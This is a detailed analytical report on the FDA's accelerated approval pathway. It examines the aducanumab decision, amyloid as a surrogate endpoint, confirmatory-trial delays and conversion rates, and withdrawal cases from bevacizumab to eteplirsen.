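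Knopman, Jones and Greicius (2021), in *Failure to demonstrate efficacy of aducanumab*, wrote that Biogen based its claim that the drug worked on post hoc analyses (ones chosen after seeing the data). Budd Haeberlein and colleagues correctly replied that the EMERGE result came from the analysis planned in advance, but the ENGAGE result did too. The post hoc part was the argument for giving ENGAGE less weight.

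### From rejection to accelerated approval

In June 2019 the FDA agreed to analyze the data jointly with Biogen. Over the next year the two sides had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges, according to *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), by the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce. Biogen applied for traditional approval in July 2020.

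That November, the FDA asked its outside advisers whether they could treat EMERGE as the primary evidence that the drug worked, given the conflicting result in ENGAGE. Ten voted no and one was uncertain, according to *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease* (Dunn, 2021). Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office, had told the meeting that the agency was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy," so the committee never voted on whether amyloid was a good enough surrogate.

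An internal FDA council met on March 31 and April 7, 2021. Its minutes appear in the House committees' *Aduhelm Investigation* (2022), a collection of agency documents. Most members thought the evidence did not meet the standard for traditional approval and recommended a third trial. One warned that wrongly approving the drug would be worse than wrongly rejecting it, because millions of people might take it without benefiting and some would be harmed. A senior leader suggested accelerated approval followed by a confirmatory trial, but the council did not discuss the idea further.

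Within three weeks, that suggestion had become the plan. On April 26, Patrizia Cavazzoni, the director of the FDA's drug center, met with senior officials to decide. Most officials whose views are on record supported accelerated approval. The head of the statistics office dissented, saying the evidence was insufficient for any kind of approval. The FDA approved the drug on June 7 without consulting its outside advisers again.

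The FDA's 2018 guidance on Alzheimer's drugs still stated that there was "no sufficiently reliable evidence" that an effect on amyloid was reasonably likely to predict a benefit. FDA officials told the committees that newer data, including early trials of two other antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, had changed their view.

Three of the FDA's advisers resigned within weeks of the approval. One called it "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history." The first label covered everyone with Alzheimer's, although the trials had enrolled only people at an early stage. The FDA narrowed the label a month later, at Biogen's request.

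The House committees spent 18 months investigating and concluded that the review was "rife with irregularities." One of their main complaints was that Biogen and the FDA had written a joint briefing document for the advisers. The agency had done this only nine times before, all for cancer drugs. During the drafting, FDA staff asked Biogen to take a paragraph the agency had written and move it to the company's section. The FDA's statisticians, who doubted the drug, saw the draft only two or three days before their comments were due.

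The FDA had also finished a review of its own conduct eight days before the approval. The agency found the close contact with Biogen unusual but appropriate, given the need for Alzheimer's drugs, and agreed that the joint document had been a mistake. The irregularities make it harder to trust the agency's reading of ambiguous data, because the staff who had worked with Biogen on the analysis were among those who recommended approval. But the irregularities don't show that the drug fails to work. Congress tightened the rules for accelerated approval in December 2022, the month the committees published their report.

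### The price, Medicare and ENVISION

Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year for a patient of average weight. The company internally projected peak sales of $18 billion a year. One estimate put the cost to Medicare, the federal insurance program that covers most older Americans, at $12 billion in a single year. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, which assesses whether drugs are worth their price, estimated that $3,000 to $8,400 would be a fair price, but only if the drug worked. Medicare raised its monthly premium for 2022 by $21.60, partly to prepare for the expense.

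Few patients took the drug. Large hospital systems, including the Cleveland Clinic, declined to offer it, and Biogen sold only $3 million of it in 2021. The company cut the price by about half starting in January 2022.

In April 2022 Medicare announced that it would pay for amyloid antibodies with accelerated approval only for patients in FDA-approved randomized trials or studies supported by the National Institutes of Health. Antibodies with traditional approval could get broader coverage if patients joined a study that tracked their results. In effect, Medicare refused to pay for routine use until someone had shown a benefit. The decision ended most of aducanumab's remaining commercial prospects, and within a month Biogen had begun dismantling its sales operation.

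The FDA had given Biogen until August 2029 to complete a confirmatory trial. Biogen started one, called ENVISION, but stopped it in 2024 when the company dropped aducanumab, so no third trial resolved the conflicting results of EMERGE and ENGAGE.

### What the surrogate replaced

Even someone who accepted the amyloid hypothesis could object to the approval, because Biogen had already measured patients' decline in trials with more than 3,000 people, and the FDA's advisers had found the results unconvincing. The agency set those results aside and relied on amyloid to predict what such trials would show. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that when the pathway was used as a "salvage option" for a drug that fell short of full approval, people they interviewed took this as a sign that the drug would not later be shown to work.

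Dunn, Stein and Cavazzoni (2021) gave the FDA's response in *Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer Disease*. They agreed with the advisers that the clinical data were not adequate on their own, but considered them strongly suggestive of a benefit. They also pointed out that the law requires a surrogate to be only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit. They argued that the older antibodies had failed because those drugs removed too little amyloid. Patients had told the agency that they would accept some uncertainty, they added, and those who waited years for another trial would lose abilities they could not get back.

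This is a defensible reading of the law. The standard doesn't limit accelerated approval to drugs without outcome data, and it makes sense to consider a biomarker alongside an inconclusive trial. The weakness is that the FDA used EMERGE twice, as evidence that the drug worked and as evidence that removing amyloid slows decline. The second use adds little to the first. Independent evidence that removing amyloid slows decline had to come from other drugs, which in early 2021 meant fairly small trials of lecanemab and donanemab.

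ENGAGE directly tested the surrogate, and amyloid removal predicted the clinical result poorly. The high dose removed 83 percent as much amyloid in ENGAGE as in EMERGE, where the observed benefit was 0.39 points. If the benefit were proportional to the amyloid removed, ENGAGE should have found a benefit of about 0.33 points, but its confidence interval extends only to 0.26. The true effect in EMERGE could have been smaller than 0.39, which would reduce the conflict between the trials but also weaken the case for the drug.

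Perhaps patients benefit only when nearly all their amyloid is gone. Since 31 percent of scanned high-dose patients reached the "negative" level in ENGAGE and 48 percent did in EMERGE, we would then expect a benefit of about 0.25 points in ENGAGE, which the trial's confidence interval only just includes. Another marker, the size of the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, moved in a worrying direction. These spaces usually expand as brain tissue is lost, and they grew more in patients on aducanumab than in those on placebo, although researchers found no effect on whole-brain volume.

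FDA staff disagreed about how to judge the surrogate. The statisticians found little or no correlation in EMERGE between how much amyloid a patient lost and how much that patient declined. The clinical pharmacologists replied that comparisons between individual patients can mislead, and that groups with larger average reductions in amyloid had declined less. This trial-level association matters more than the patient-level one, but according to the statisticians it depended heavily on the small first trial, which was shorter and had a weaker design.

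### Whether lecanemab and donanemab vindicate amyloid

Larger trials of the two other antibodies gave the surrogate much better support. Lecanemab, from Eisai and Biogen, received accelerated approval in January 2023 for removing amyloid. By then the results of its large trial, Clarity AD, were already out. Among 1,795 patients with early Alzheimer's, those on lecanemab worsened by 1.21 points on the CDR-SB over 18 months and those on placebo by 1.66, a difference of 0.45 points (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.67). The FDA converted the accelerated approval to a traditional one in July 2023.

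Eli Lilly's donanemab received traditional approval in July 2024. In its large trial, TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2, patients on the drug worsened by about 0.7 points less than those on placebo over 18 months. Both drugs removed a great deal of amyloid and slowed decline, as the FDA had predicted in 2021.

A third antibody, Roche's gantenerumab, failed in two large trials in 2022. It removed an intermediate amount of amyloid, and when researchers combined the two trials, they found a small but statistically significant benefit. That fits the idea that a drug has to remove a lot of amyloid for a single trial to detect an effect.

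These results make it more plausible that aducanumab's 0.39-point benefit in EMERGE was real, since it is close to lecanemab's. They don't prove it, because antibodies that bind different forms of amyloid can differ in both benefit and harm, and no later trial explains why ENGAGE failed. They also don't show that the FDA had to act when it did. Clarity AD's results came out 15 months after aducanumab's approval. If the agency had waited for them, it would have had much better evidence about amyloid, though still only two conflicting trials of aducanumab.

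### Whether the benefit is large enough to matter

Lecanemab's 0.45-point difference is small on an 18-point scale, and less than the half-point minimum change in one patient's score. Heidebrink and Paulson note that experts have not agreed on what counts as a meaningful difference, but some have proposed a threshold of a one-point decline in a year for a person with mild cognitive impairment.

That comparison is harsher than it looks, because the proposed threshold describes a change in one person, while the trial result is an average. An average of 0.45 could mean that everyone gained a little, or that 45 patients in 100 were spared a full point of decline and the rest gained nothing. Patients on placebo worsened by only 1.66 points, so a drug would have had to prevent 60 percent of that decline to reach an average benefit of one point. FDA reviewers went further and told the internal council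 that any change on the scale is meaningful to patients.

The effect can also be described as a delay. If patients decline at a steady rate, those on lecanemab took 18 months to reach the point patients on placebo reached in about 13. Heidebrink and Paulson put the delay at roughly six months. The drugs may become clearly worthwhile if the delay keeps growing with longer treatment. If it stays at five or six months, patients and families have to decide whether that is worth an infusion every few weeks, repeated brain scans and the risk of harm.

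The main harm is swelling or bleeding in the brain, which doctors call amyloid-related imaging abnormalities (ARIA) because they usually find it on scans. In the two aducanumab trials, 41 percent of patients on the approved high dose had one or both, compared with 10 percent on placebo. Most had no symptoms, and about 1.5 percent of high-dose patients had a serious episode. Among high-dose patients, about 20 percent of those without the ApoE4 gene variant had swelling, compared with 65 percent of those with two copies.

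Swelling was less common with the later drugs. It affected about 13 percent of patients on lecanemab and 24 percent on donanemab, compared with about 2 percent on placebo in each trial. Three patients in the donanemab trial died after serious ARIA.

ARIA can also bias the results. A patient who pauses treatment because of swelling may guess that they are getting the drug, and so may the relative whose answers help determine the CDR-SB score. When the effect is less than half a point, even slightly more hopeful answers could account for some of it. In the aducanumab trials, the clinicians who did the scoring did not know who had ARIA, and the FDA found similar results in EMERGE patients with and without it. A large bias is therefore less likely, though a small one is still possible.

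### Pooled analyses of amyloid removal

In April 2026 Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, released an analysis of 17 trials of seven amyloid antibodies, with 20,342 participants. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Amyloid-targeting Alzheimer’s drugs ‘probably’ not effective* (2026) reports that the reviewers concluded any effect on thinking or dementia severity at 18 months was "trivial." They found at best a small effect on daily functioning. Hoffman's *Cochrane finds Alzheimer’s drugs ineffective, as experts slam the review* reports that they also concluded removing amyloid did not seem to bring meaningful benefits.

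Many Alzheimer's researchers objected because 15 of the 17 trials tested drugs that had failed or left the market (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). This is a good objection to the average. If all 17 trials were the same size, and 15 found no effect while two found a benefit of 0.45 points, the average benefit would be about 0.05 points, which would describe neither the failed drugs nor the ones doctors now prescribe. But leaving out the failed drugs does not make lecanemab's effect larger, and readers who consider 0.45 points trivial can reach Cochrane's conclusion from Clarity AD alone.

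The failed drugs belong in a test of the surrogate if researchers compare them with the other drugs instead of averaging them all together. Chen, Hutchison and colleagues (2026) describe several such comparisons in *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint*. Biogen employees wrote the review with academic researchers, and they argue for the surrogate. Across the treatment groups in trials of the newer antibodies, the rank correlation between amyloid removal and slower decline was 0.78, where 1 would mean that the groups ranked in the same order on both measures.

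The correlation rises from 0.78 to 0.84 without the high-dose group in ENGAGE. Chen and colleagues justify presenting the higher figure by citing the fast-declining patients and lower doses in ENGAGE. But that group is the clearest case in which a drug removed a lot of amyloid without helping, so 0.78 is the fairer number. The 0.78 figure is also based on less information than the number of data points suggests, because different doses in the same trial share one placebo group. Within lecanemab's mid-stage trial alone, the correlation across five doses was 0.80, but with so few points it was not statistically significant.

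Other researchers have reached opposite conclusions from much of the same evidence. Chen and colleagues cite Ackley and colleagues' analysis of 14 randomized trials, which found that reducing amyloid did not substantially improve cognition. Pang and colleagues later corrected what they considered inconsistencies in the data, added newer trials and found a significant effect. Researchers disagree about both whether an effect exists and whether it is substantial, and the newer trials provide more evidence on the first question than the second.

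The evidence for amyloid also comes mainly from one type of drug, unlike the evidence for blood pressure. Drugs that block amyloid production have failed in large trials, but they reduced plaque too little to show whether removing it another way would help. For now, amyloid removal looks like a reasonable guide to whether a new antibody will slow decline, though it poorly predicts whether patients will notice the difference. Companies that use amyloid removal to win accelerated approval still have to measure decline.

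## How often does confirmation arrive, and why is it late?

Biogen dropped aducanumab before finishing its confirmatory trial, but for most accelerated approvals, the FDA does eventually learn whether the drug helps patients. Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval*, an analysis by an advocacy group that favors the pathway, covers 344 approvals from June 1992 to December 2024. The FDA had converted 189 of them (55 percent) to traditional approval, and 45 (13 percent) had been withdrawn. The other 110 were still pending, and 87 of those were less than five years old.

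### Conversion and withdrawal rates

Other published conversion rates range from 38 to 75 percent, mainly because researchers counted different drugs at different times after approval. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* (Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues, 2022), written by employees of the drug company Amgen, covers approvals for every disease. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) covers only cancer approvals. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) focuses on cancer approvals at least five years old.

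Two studies examined accelerated approvals for conditions other than cancer. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* (Omae, Onishi and colleagues, 2022) covers the period from 1992, and a 2025 study that AJMC described starts in 2013.

| Study | Approvals counted | Converted | Withdrawn | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beakes-Read and colleagues | 278, all diseases, 1992–2021 | 50% | 12% | 38% |
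| Tibau and colleagues | 166, cancer, 1992–2022 | 61% | 18% | 20% |
| Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff | 46, cancer, 2013–2017 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Omae and colleagues | 57, outside cancer, 1992–2018 | 75% | 7% | 18% |
| AJMC | 50, outside cancer, 2013–2024 | 38% | 6% | 56% |

Most of the unconverted approvals were recent and still pending, so the 50 percent figure does not mean that half of the drugs failed. The FDA had converted 44 of the 52 approvals from the pathway's first decade, 44 of the 59 from its second, and only 51 of the 167 from its third. Another 102 from the third decade were still pending. The age of the approvals also explains much of the gap between the two non-cancer studies. Also, 40 percent of the approvals that Omae and colleagues counted were for HIV drugs, whose benefit companies could confirm relatively quickly.

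Withdrawals tend to come later than conversions, so early counts understate them. When FDA officials reviewed 25 years of accelerated cancer approvals, 5 percent had ended in withdrawal and 40 percent still had unfinished trials (Mezher, 2018, *Accelerated Approval in Oncology*). The withdrawn share had reached about 12 percent by 2022 and 18 percent by August 2024. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* reports that the share rises to 23 percent when pending approvals are excluded. That is the better estimate of how often resolved cancer approvals end in withdrawal, although the drugs still pending may do worse.

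### How many trials are late

The Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, reviewed the pathway after the aducanumab decision. HHS OIG's 2022 report, *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, covers the same 278 approvals as the Amgen study. Of these, 104 had incomplete confirmatory trials, and 35 of those 104 (34 percent) had at least one trial past its original completion date. On average they were about 20 months late, according to Medical Economics' *FDA accelerates drug approvals but then some follow up trials lag*. Four were between 5 and 12 years late.

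*Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* (Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, 2023) found that 54 percent of trials were late. The study looked at approvals from 2012 to mid-2021 and counted the 100 trials that companies had finished, or should have finished, by September 2021. The Inspector General's figure is lower because it leaves out trials that finished late and because its 104 incomplete approvals include many whose deadlines had not yet arrived.

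Of the 54 late trials, 27 had met the FDA's requirements, a median of one year after the deadline. Another 24 were still unfinished and a median of 1.8 years overdue. The remaining three ended when the company withdrew the drug's approved use.

Beakes-Read and colleagues reached a much more favorable conclusion by defining lateness differently. They set aside the 77 pending approvals that were less than 3.2 years old, the median time to conversion. Of the 30 older ones, they classified 22 as on time, but 12 of those were meeting revised deadlines that the FDA had accepted. Five others had trials that did not confirm a benefit, and three had missed both their original and any revised deadlines. Patients wait just as long for confirmation when a deadline is revised, even though the revision may be fair to the company. The FDA does not routinely publish the revised deadlines.

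### What the FDA accepts as confirmation

The FDA often converts an accelerated approval to a traditional one after the drug does well on another surrogate. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff found that the FDA had converted 29 of the 46 older cancer approvals, but only 20 of the 46 had shown longer survival or better quality of life in a confirmatory trial. The FDA therefore converted at least nine without a confirmatory trial showing either benefit.

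The researchers also examined the basis for all 48 conversions among cancer approvals granted from 2013 to 2023:

| Basis for conversion | Conversions |
|---|---|
| Overall survival | 19 (40%) |
| Progression-free survival | 21 (44%) |
| Response rate and duration of response | 5 (10%) |
| Response rate alone | 2 (4%) |
| Converted despite a negative trial | 1 (2%) |

Over the longer period from 1992 to 2022, Tibau and colleagues found a survival gain in 34 of 102 converted approvals, or 33 percent. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (Skydel, Egilman and colleagues, 2022) reports that earlier research found a gain for one in five cancer drugs with accelerated approval, converted or not. The two results are close when all 166 approvals that Tibau and colleagues began with are counted, because 34 is 20 percent of 166.

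Some of the other drugs may still help patients. Crossover and later treatments can hide a survival gain, and only 35 of the 102 confirmatory trials reported quality of life, which improved in 14. Tibau and colleagues also graded the trials on a European Society for Medical Oncology scale that covers treatment results, side effects and quality of life. Of the 98 trials they could grade, 46 showed high benefit, 29 intermediate and 23 low. The pathway looks better on this scale than on survival alone, but nearly a quarter of the graded trials still showed low benefit.

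In the 2025 study, 10 of 19 conversions outside cancer relied on surrogates. Seven used the same endpoint as the original approval. In such cases the second trial can show that the first result was not due to chance, or that the effect lasts, but it cannot show that the surrogate predicts a benefit.

Confirmatory trials can also use surrogates, and how much this matters depends on the surrogate. In Omae and colleagues' study, 39 of the 52 confirmatory trials that the FDA required for HIV drugs used a laboratory measure as a main endpoint. That was reasonable because viral load had become a well-tested surrogate by the late 1990s, but response rate has no comparable record in cancer.

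FDA officials defend using response rate to confirm drugs for some rare cancers. Gautam Mehta, a reviewer in the agency's cancer center, told The Cancer Letter (2022) that the FDA mostly does this when a genetic or other marker defines a small group of patients, many of them respond, and a randomized trial may not be possible. Longer follow-up then shows whether the responses last. This is a sensible compromise if the tumors would otherwise cause symptoms or death within months, but doctors still have no comparison of survival and are unlikely to get one later.

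Once the FDA converts an approval, it gives up much of its power to get that comparison. Edward Cliff said in AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) that conversion makes it harder to ensure that further trials finish on time and to withdraw the drug. Ian Liu, who led both the cancer study and the 2025 study, told Craven in *Study: Most nononcology accelerated approval pivotal trials use surrogate endpoints* (2025) that companies have little reason to test clinical outcomes voluntarily, because the result could be negative.

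### Whether confirmation is getting faster

The typical wait for cancer drugs appears to have fallen sharply. *Trends in time to withdrawal and full approval* (Jenei, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) compared approvals from 1992–2013 with those from 2014–2024. The median time to conversion to full approval fell from 4.3 to 2.3 years, and the median time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 to 3.2 years.

Part of that improvement arises because the medians include only drugs that have already converted. Suppose eight drugs convert at a rate of one a year, so the median is 4.5 years. Someone who checks after four years will see only the first four conversions and report a median of 2.5 years. Many approvals from 2014–2024 have not yet converted, and the slowest will raise the median when they do. The same problem affects times to withdrawal.

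Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff found that among cancer approvals from 2013 to 2017, the time to conversion rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years, while the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years. Recent approvals had less time to convert, but that would make the later figure look shorter, so it cannot explain the rise. However, the study included only 29 conversions over those five years, so a few unusual drugs could have changed the result.

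There is firmer evidence that the FDA has become quicker to remove drugs. About half of the pathway's withdrawals up to May 2022 had come since January 2021, according to HHS OIG. Friends of Cancer Research reports that the deadlines companies agree to at approval have also become shorter in recent years. These deadlines avoid the problem with medians because they are set in advance, but they show only what companies have promised.

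The wait is longer outside cancer, where Omae and colleagues estimated a median of 53 months (about 4.4 years) from accelerated to traditional approval, compared with 3.2 years for all diseases in the Amgen study. Their estimate accounts for drugs that have not yet converted, so it is a more realistic guide to how long a newly approved drug will take. A median based only on completed conversions would generally be shorter.

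### Which drugs convert soonest

Drugs convert sooner when the confirmatory trial has already begun at the time of approval. In the FDA's analysis of cancer approvals, the median time to conversion was 3.0 years when the trial was underway and 5.0 years when it was not. For withdrawals, the medians were 3.8 and 7.3 years. Tibau and colleagues found a similar gap for conversions, and several others:

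| Cancer approvals later converted | Median years to conversion if yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory trial underway at approval | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| FDA gave the application a faster "priority" review | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| Label carried the FDA's most serious safety warning | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| First trial showed low benefit on the European scale | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Confirmatory trial showed longer survival | 2.2 | 3.7 |

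An early start saves time, but it probably doesn't account for the whole difference. Companies may start sooner when they have more confidence in a drug. The trial was underway for 75 percent of the cancer approvals that the FDA converted, but for only 11 of the 21 withdrawn ones that The Cancer Letter listed. If the FDA required every company to start early, trials of weaker drugs would produce results sooner than if they had started late, but those drugs' approvals might not convert as quickly as those of stronger drugs do now.

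Confirming a benefit also takes less time when the drug is more effective. By the formula for the number of events required, a trial needs about 65 deaths to show a significant benefit if the drug halves the death rate, and about 630 if it lowers the rate by 20 percent. So a slow trial is a mild reason to doubt the drug, even if its maker is working hard to finish the trial. Tibau and colleagues suggest that doctors and patients treat delay as a reason for caution.

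### Why companies may delay

Once a drug is on the market, a confirmatory trial costs its maker money, and a negative result could end sales. The Inspector General wrote that such companies "may have little incentive to complete trials promptly" (quoted in Craven, 2022, *OIG raises concerns about accelerated approval pathway*).

Not every company gains by waiting, though. Skydel and colleagues followed 38 drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2017. For the 22 that converted to regular approval, median yearly spending by Medicare and Medicaid was $35 million per drug before conversion and $199 million afterward. Conversion probably did not cause most of the increase, because sales of new drugs tend to grow anyway and 17 of the 22 also gained approval for other uses. But a confirmatory trial in patients with an earlier stage of cancer can open a larger market, which gives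 a company reason to hurry if it expects a good result. Companies have more reason to wait when they doubt their drug, which is also when patients most need the result.

Penalties for lateness were also weak. The FDA could withdraw a drug whose confirmatory trial was late, but it told the Inspector General that withdrawal was "lengthy and contentious." Doctors and patients often resist withdrawal, which may take a drug from people it is helping. Senator Ron Wyden complained that the FDA had "shied away from using its authority," according to OPB's *Drugmakers are slow to prove medicines that got a fast track* (2023).

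Skydel and colleagues cite earlier research showing that the FDA often sets deadlines that give companies more than twice as long as they need to measure the trial's main endpoint. Some of that time goes to enrolling patients, but long deadlines also let companies start slowly. An NPR investigation, reported by Michigan Public (2022), found that companies had been slow to start 50 of the outstanding confirmatory studies, or 42 percent. Lola Fashoyin-Aje, another FDA cancer official, told The Cancer Letter that companies often treat the second trial as "almost an afterthought."

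### Obstacles that companies do not control

Even a company that wants to finish its confirmatory trial may have trouble finding volunteers, since patients who can get the drug from a doctor may refuse to risk a placebo. This is one reason cancer companies often run the trial at an earlier stage of the disease. Of the 48 conversions to regular approval that Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff examined, 30 were for a different use from the original one, most often as an earlier treatment. Such a trial is easier to fill, but it may not directly test whether the drug helps the patients it was first approved for.

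This obstacle arises when the FDA approves the drug, so a company can foresee it and largely avoid it by enrolling most of its patients beforehand. That is harder when the disease is rare. In Omae and colleagues' study, the median confirmatory trial had 453 participants, about twice as many as the median trial before approval. If 2,000 Americans have a disease and one in 20 of them joins the trial each year, enrolling 453 will take about four and a half years. Companies can recruit abroad, but patients may be scattered over many hospitals and differ widely in how fast they get worse.

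Some diseases also progress too slowly for a trial to give a quick answer. The FDA takes this into account when it sets deadlines. Deshmukh and colleagues found that companies had a median of 8.7 years to complete trials in genetic diseases and 3.5 years in cancer. Slow progression therefore explains long waits better than it explains missed deadlines. Of the 16 trials outside cancer that companies had finished or should have finished, 15 were late, but 13 of those were for blood disorders, where the median deadline was only 2.5 years. Some of those deadlines may have been unrealistic from the start.

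If a better treatment becomes standard while a trial is running, patients may no longer accept the planned comparison, and the company may have to redesign the trial. BioPharma Dive, a trade news site, lists changes in standard care and drugs changing owners among the main causes of trial delays identified in the Inspector General's review. A sale can interrupt a trial for business rather than scientific reasons.

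### How much delay is avoidable

Researchers have not worked out how much delay comes from weak incentives and how much from real difficulty. Deshmukh and colleagues could not identify the reasons for the delays they counted. The Amgen study gives reasons for the 12 approvals with revised deadlines:

- In four cases, all in cancer, progression events came more slowly than expected.
- In three, the COVID-19 pandemic interfered.
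- In two, the trial depended on another study that was itself late.
- In two, the company had to revise the trial plan after a request or comments from the FDA.
- In one, the FDA's website gave no explanation beyond a new date for the final trial plan.

Most of these reasons sound legitimate, and the first may even be good news if patients are staying well for longer. But the list covers deadlines the FDA had agreed to revise, so it probably overrepresents legitimate reasons.

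A trial's start date roughly separates the two kinds of delay. Once patients are enrolling, a company has limited control over how quickly they volunteer or how soon their disease progresses. It has much more control over whether the trial begins before approval, although disagreements with the FDA about the design can delay even a willing company. In Tibau and colleagues' study, the 21 of 102 converted cancer drugs without a trial underway at approval took nearly three years longer to convert than the rest. Some of that gap reflects weaker drugs, but late starts are the part of the delay that companies and the FDA could most easily have prevented.

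## What happens when a confirmatory trial fails or never reports?

If a confirmatory trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the drug's approval, but the law does not force it to. Most companies give up an approval once the agency asks. In other cases a company has resisted or the FDA has not asked, and the results have varied widely:

| Drug and use | Accelerated approval | Confirmatory trial | What happened next |
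|---|---|---|---|
| Bevacizumab, breast cancer | 2008 | Small delay in progression, no survival gain | FDA withdrew this use in 2011, 11 months after proposing to |
| Makena, preterm birth | 2011 | No benefit (2019) | FDA withdrew it in 2023, 30 months after proposing to |
| Pepaxto, multiple myeloma | 2021 | Shorter median survival (2021) | FDA withdrew it in 2024, 7 months after proposing to |
| Ocaliva, a liver disease | 2016 | No clear benefit (2021) | Company withdrew it in 2025 at the FDA's request |
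| Exondys 51, Duchenne | 2016 | No result yet; due in 2020 | Still on sale |
| Vyondys 53 and Amondys 45, Duchenne | 2019 and 2021 | Missed main endpoint (2025) | Still on sale; FDA decision due February 2027 |
| Elevidys, Duchenne | 2023 | Missed main endpoint (2023) | Traditional approval in 2024; now only for patients who can walk |

### Bevacizumab and Makena

The FDA approved bevacizumab (Avastin) for advanced breast cancer because it delayed progression. Women who took it with the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel had a median progression-free survival of 11.3 months, compared with 5.8 months on paclitaxel alone, but they did not live significantly longer. In two later trials with other chemotherapy drugs, bevacizumab delayed progression by only about one to three months and again did not extend survival. It also caused high blood pressure, bleeding and other serious side effects.

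In December 2010 the FDA proposed to withdraw bevacizumab's approval for breast cancer. Genentech, the manufacturer, became the first company to contest such a proposal at a hearing. It argued that the drug might work better with paclitaxel than with other drugs, and offered to run another trial while the approval remained in place. Women who believed bevacizumab was keeping them alive testified in its favor. The hearing panel voted 6–0 for withdrawal, and the FDA commissioner revoked the approval in November 2011.

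Doctors could still legally prescribe bevacizumab for breast cancer because it remained approved for other cancers, and Medicare said it would continue to pay. That made the withdrawal less drastic than removing a drug with only one approved use.

Makena was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby. In the trial behind its approval, 37 percent of women on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55 percent on placebo. Early birth was the surrogate for illness and death among newborns. In the confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women, Makena did not reduce even early birth. In that trial, 11.0 percent of women on the drug delivered before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5 percent on placebo, and the babies in the Makena group were no healthier.

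The company replied that the women in the second trial had been at lower risk. Fewer than a quarter of them lived in the United States, where recruitment was difficult because doctors already recommended the drug. The FDA's advisers voted 9–7 for withdrawal in October 2019. The agency proposed withdrawal a year later, held a hearing two years after that, and removed the drug in April 2023, four years after the trial's results came out.

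### Pepaxto and Ocaliva

Pepaxto, made by Oncopeptides, received accelerated approval for multiple myeloma after about 24 percent of 97 patients responded to it. Its confirmatory trial compared it with another myeloma drug in 495 patients. Patients on Pepaxto had longer progression-free survival, but their median overall survival was 19.7 months, compared with 25.0 months on the other drug. That difference could have been due to chance, but the trial showed no sign that Pepaxto lengthened life.

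The FDA proposed withdrawing Pepaxto's approval in July 2023, using a faster procedure that Congress had created the previous December, and completed the withdrawal in February 2024. The new procedure probably helped, but the case was also easier. Oncopeptides had stopped selling the drug in the United States in October 2021, so few American patients, doctors or investors still depended on it.

A confirmatory trial can fail without settling whether the drug works, as Ocaliva's did. The drug treats primary biliary cholangitis, a disease that slowly destroys the bile ducts in the liver, and the FDA approved it because it lowered a liver enzyme in the blood. In the confirmatory trial of 334 patients, about 29 percent of both the Ocaliva and placebo groups died, needed a liver transplant or had another serious event. But many patients on placebo had left the trial or started taking Ocaliva or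 a similar treatment, which could have hidden a benefit. The manufacturer, Intercept, compared treated patients with similar people in health records and reported a large benefit.

The FDA's advisers voted 13–1 in September 2024 that the benefit remained unverified. Two months later the agency refused to convert the approval to a traditional one, but left Ocaliva on the market. In December 2024 the FDA warned of serious liver injury in patients whose livers were not yet scarred. In the trial, 7 of 81 such patients on Ocaliva had needed a transplant, compared with 1 of 68 on placebo. Intercept withdrew the drug in September 2025. By then the FDA had approved two other drugs for the disease.

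In this case, it took evidence of harm, not just the lack of a proven benefit, to end sales. An ineffective but fairly safe drug may therefore stay on the market longer than a harmful one.

### The dispute over eteplirsen

Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle from damage. Most lose the ability to walk by their early teens, and they die early of heart or lung failure. Eteplirsen (Exondys 51), made by Sarepta Therapeutics, makes cells skip exon 51, a segment of the dystrophin gene's instructions, so that the cells can make a shortened protein. It suits about 13 percent of patients. Researchers hoped the drug would slow Duchenne because people with Becker muscular dystrophy, a milder disease, naturally make a similar short protein.

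Sarepta's main study had 12 patients. *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (Borio, 2016), a memo by the FDA's acting chief scientist, describes two ways of measuring the patients' dystrophin. One counts a muscle fiber as positive if it contains any dystrophin. By that method, Sarepta reported an increase from 1.1 to 17.4 percent of fibers. The other, the western blot, measures how much dystrophin the muscle contains, which was about 0.9 percent of normal after 180 weeks.

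Even that figure was hard to interpret. Only three patients had usable samples from before treatment, so the researchers added samples from six boys outside the study, and all of these comparison samples came from a different muscle than the samples taken after treatment. In a second study, with better samples from 12 boys, dystrophin rose by only 0.22 to 0.32 percent of the normal amount over 48 weeks.

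Key FDA staff thought patients would need about 10 percent of the normal dystrophin level to benefit. In April 2016 the agency's outside advisers voted 7–6 that the dystrophin data did not support accelerated approval. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug center, decided in July to approve eteplirsen anyway. Ellis Unger, who headed the office that oversaw the review, appealed. He accepted that the drug produced some dystrophin, but did not think so little was reasonably likely to help patients. According to RAPS, he wrote that this might be the first time a center director had overruled both the reviewers and an advisory committee on whether a drug worked.

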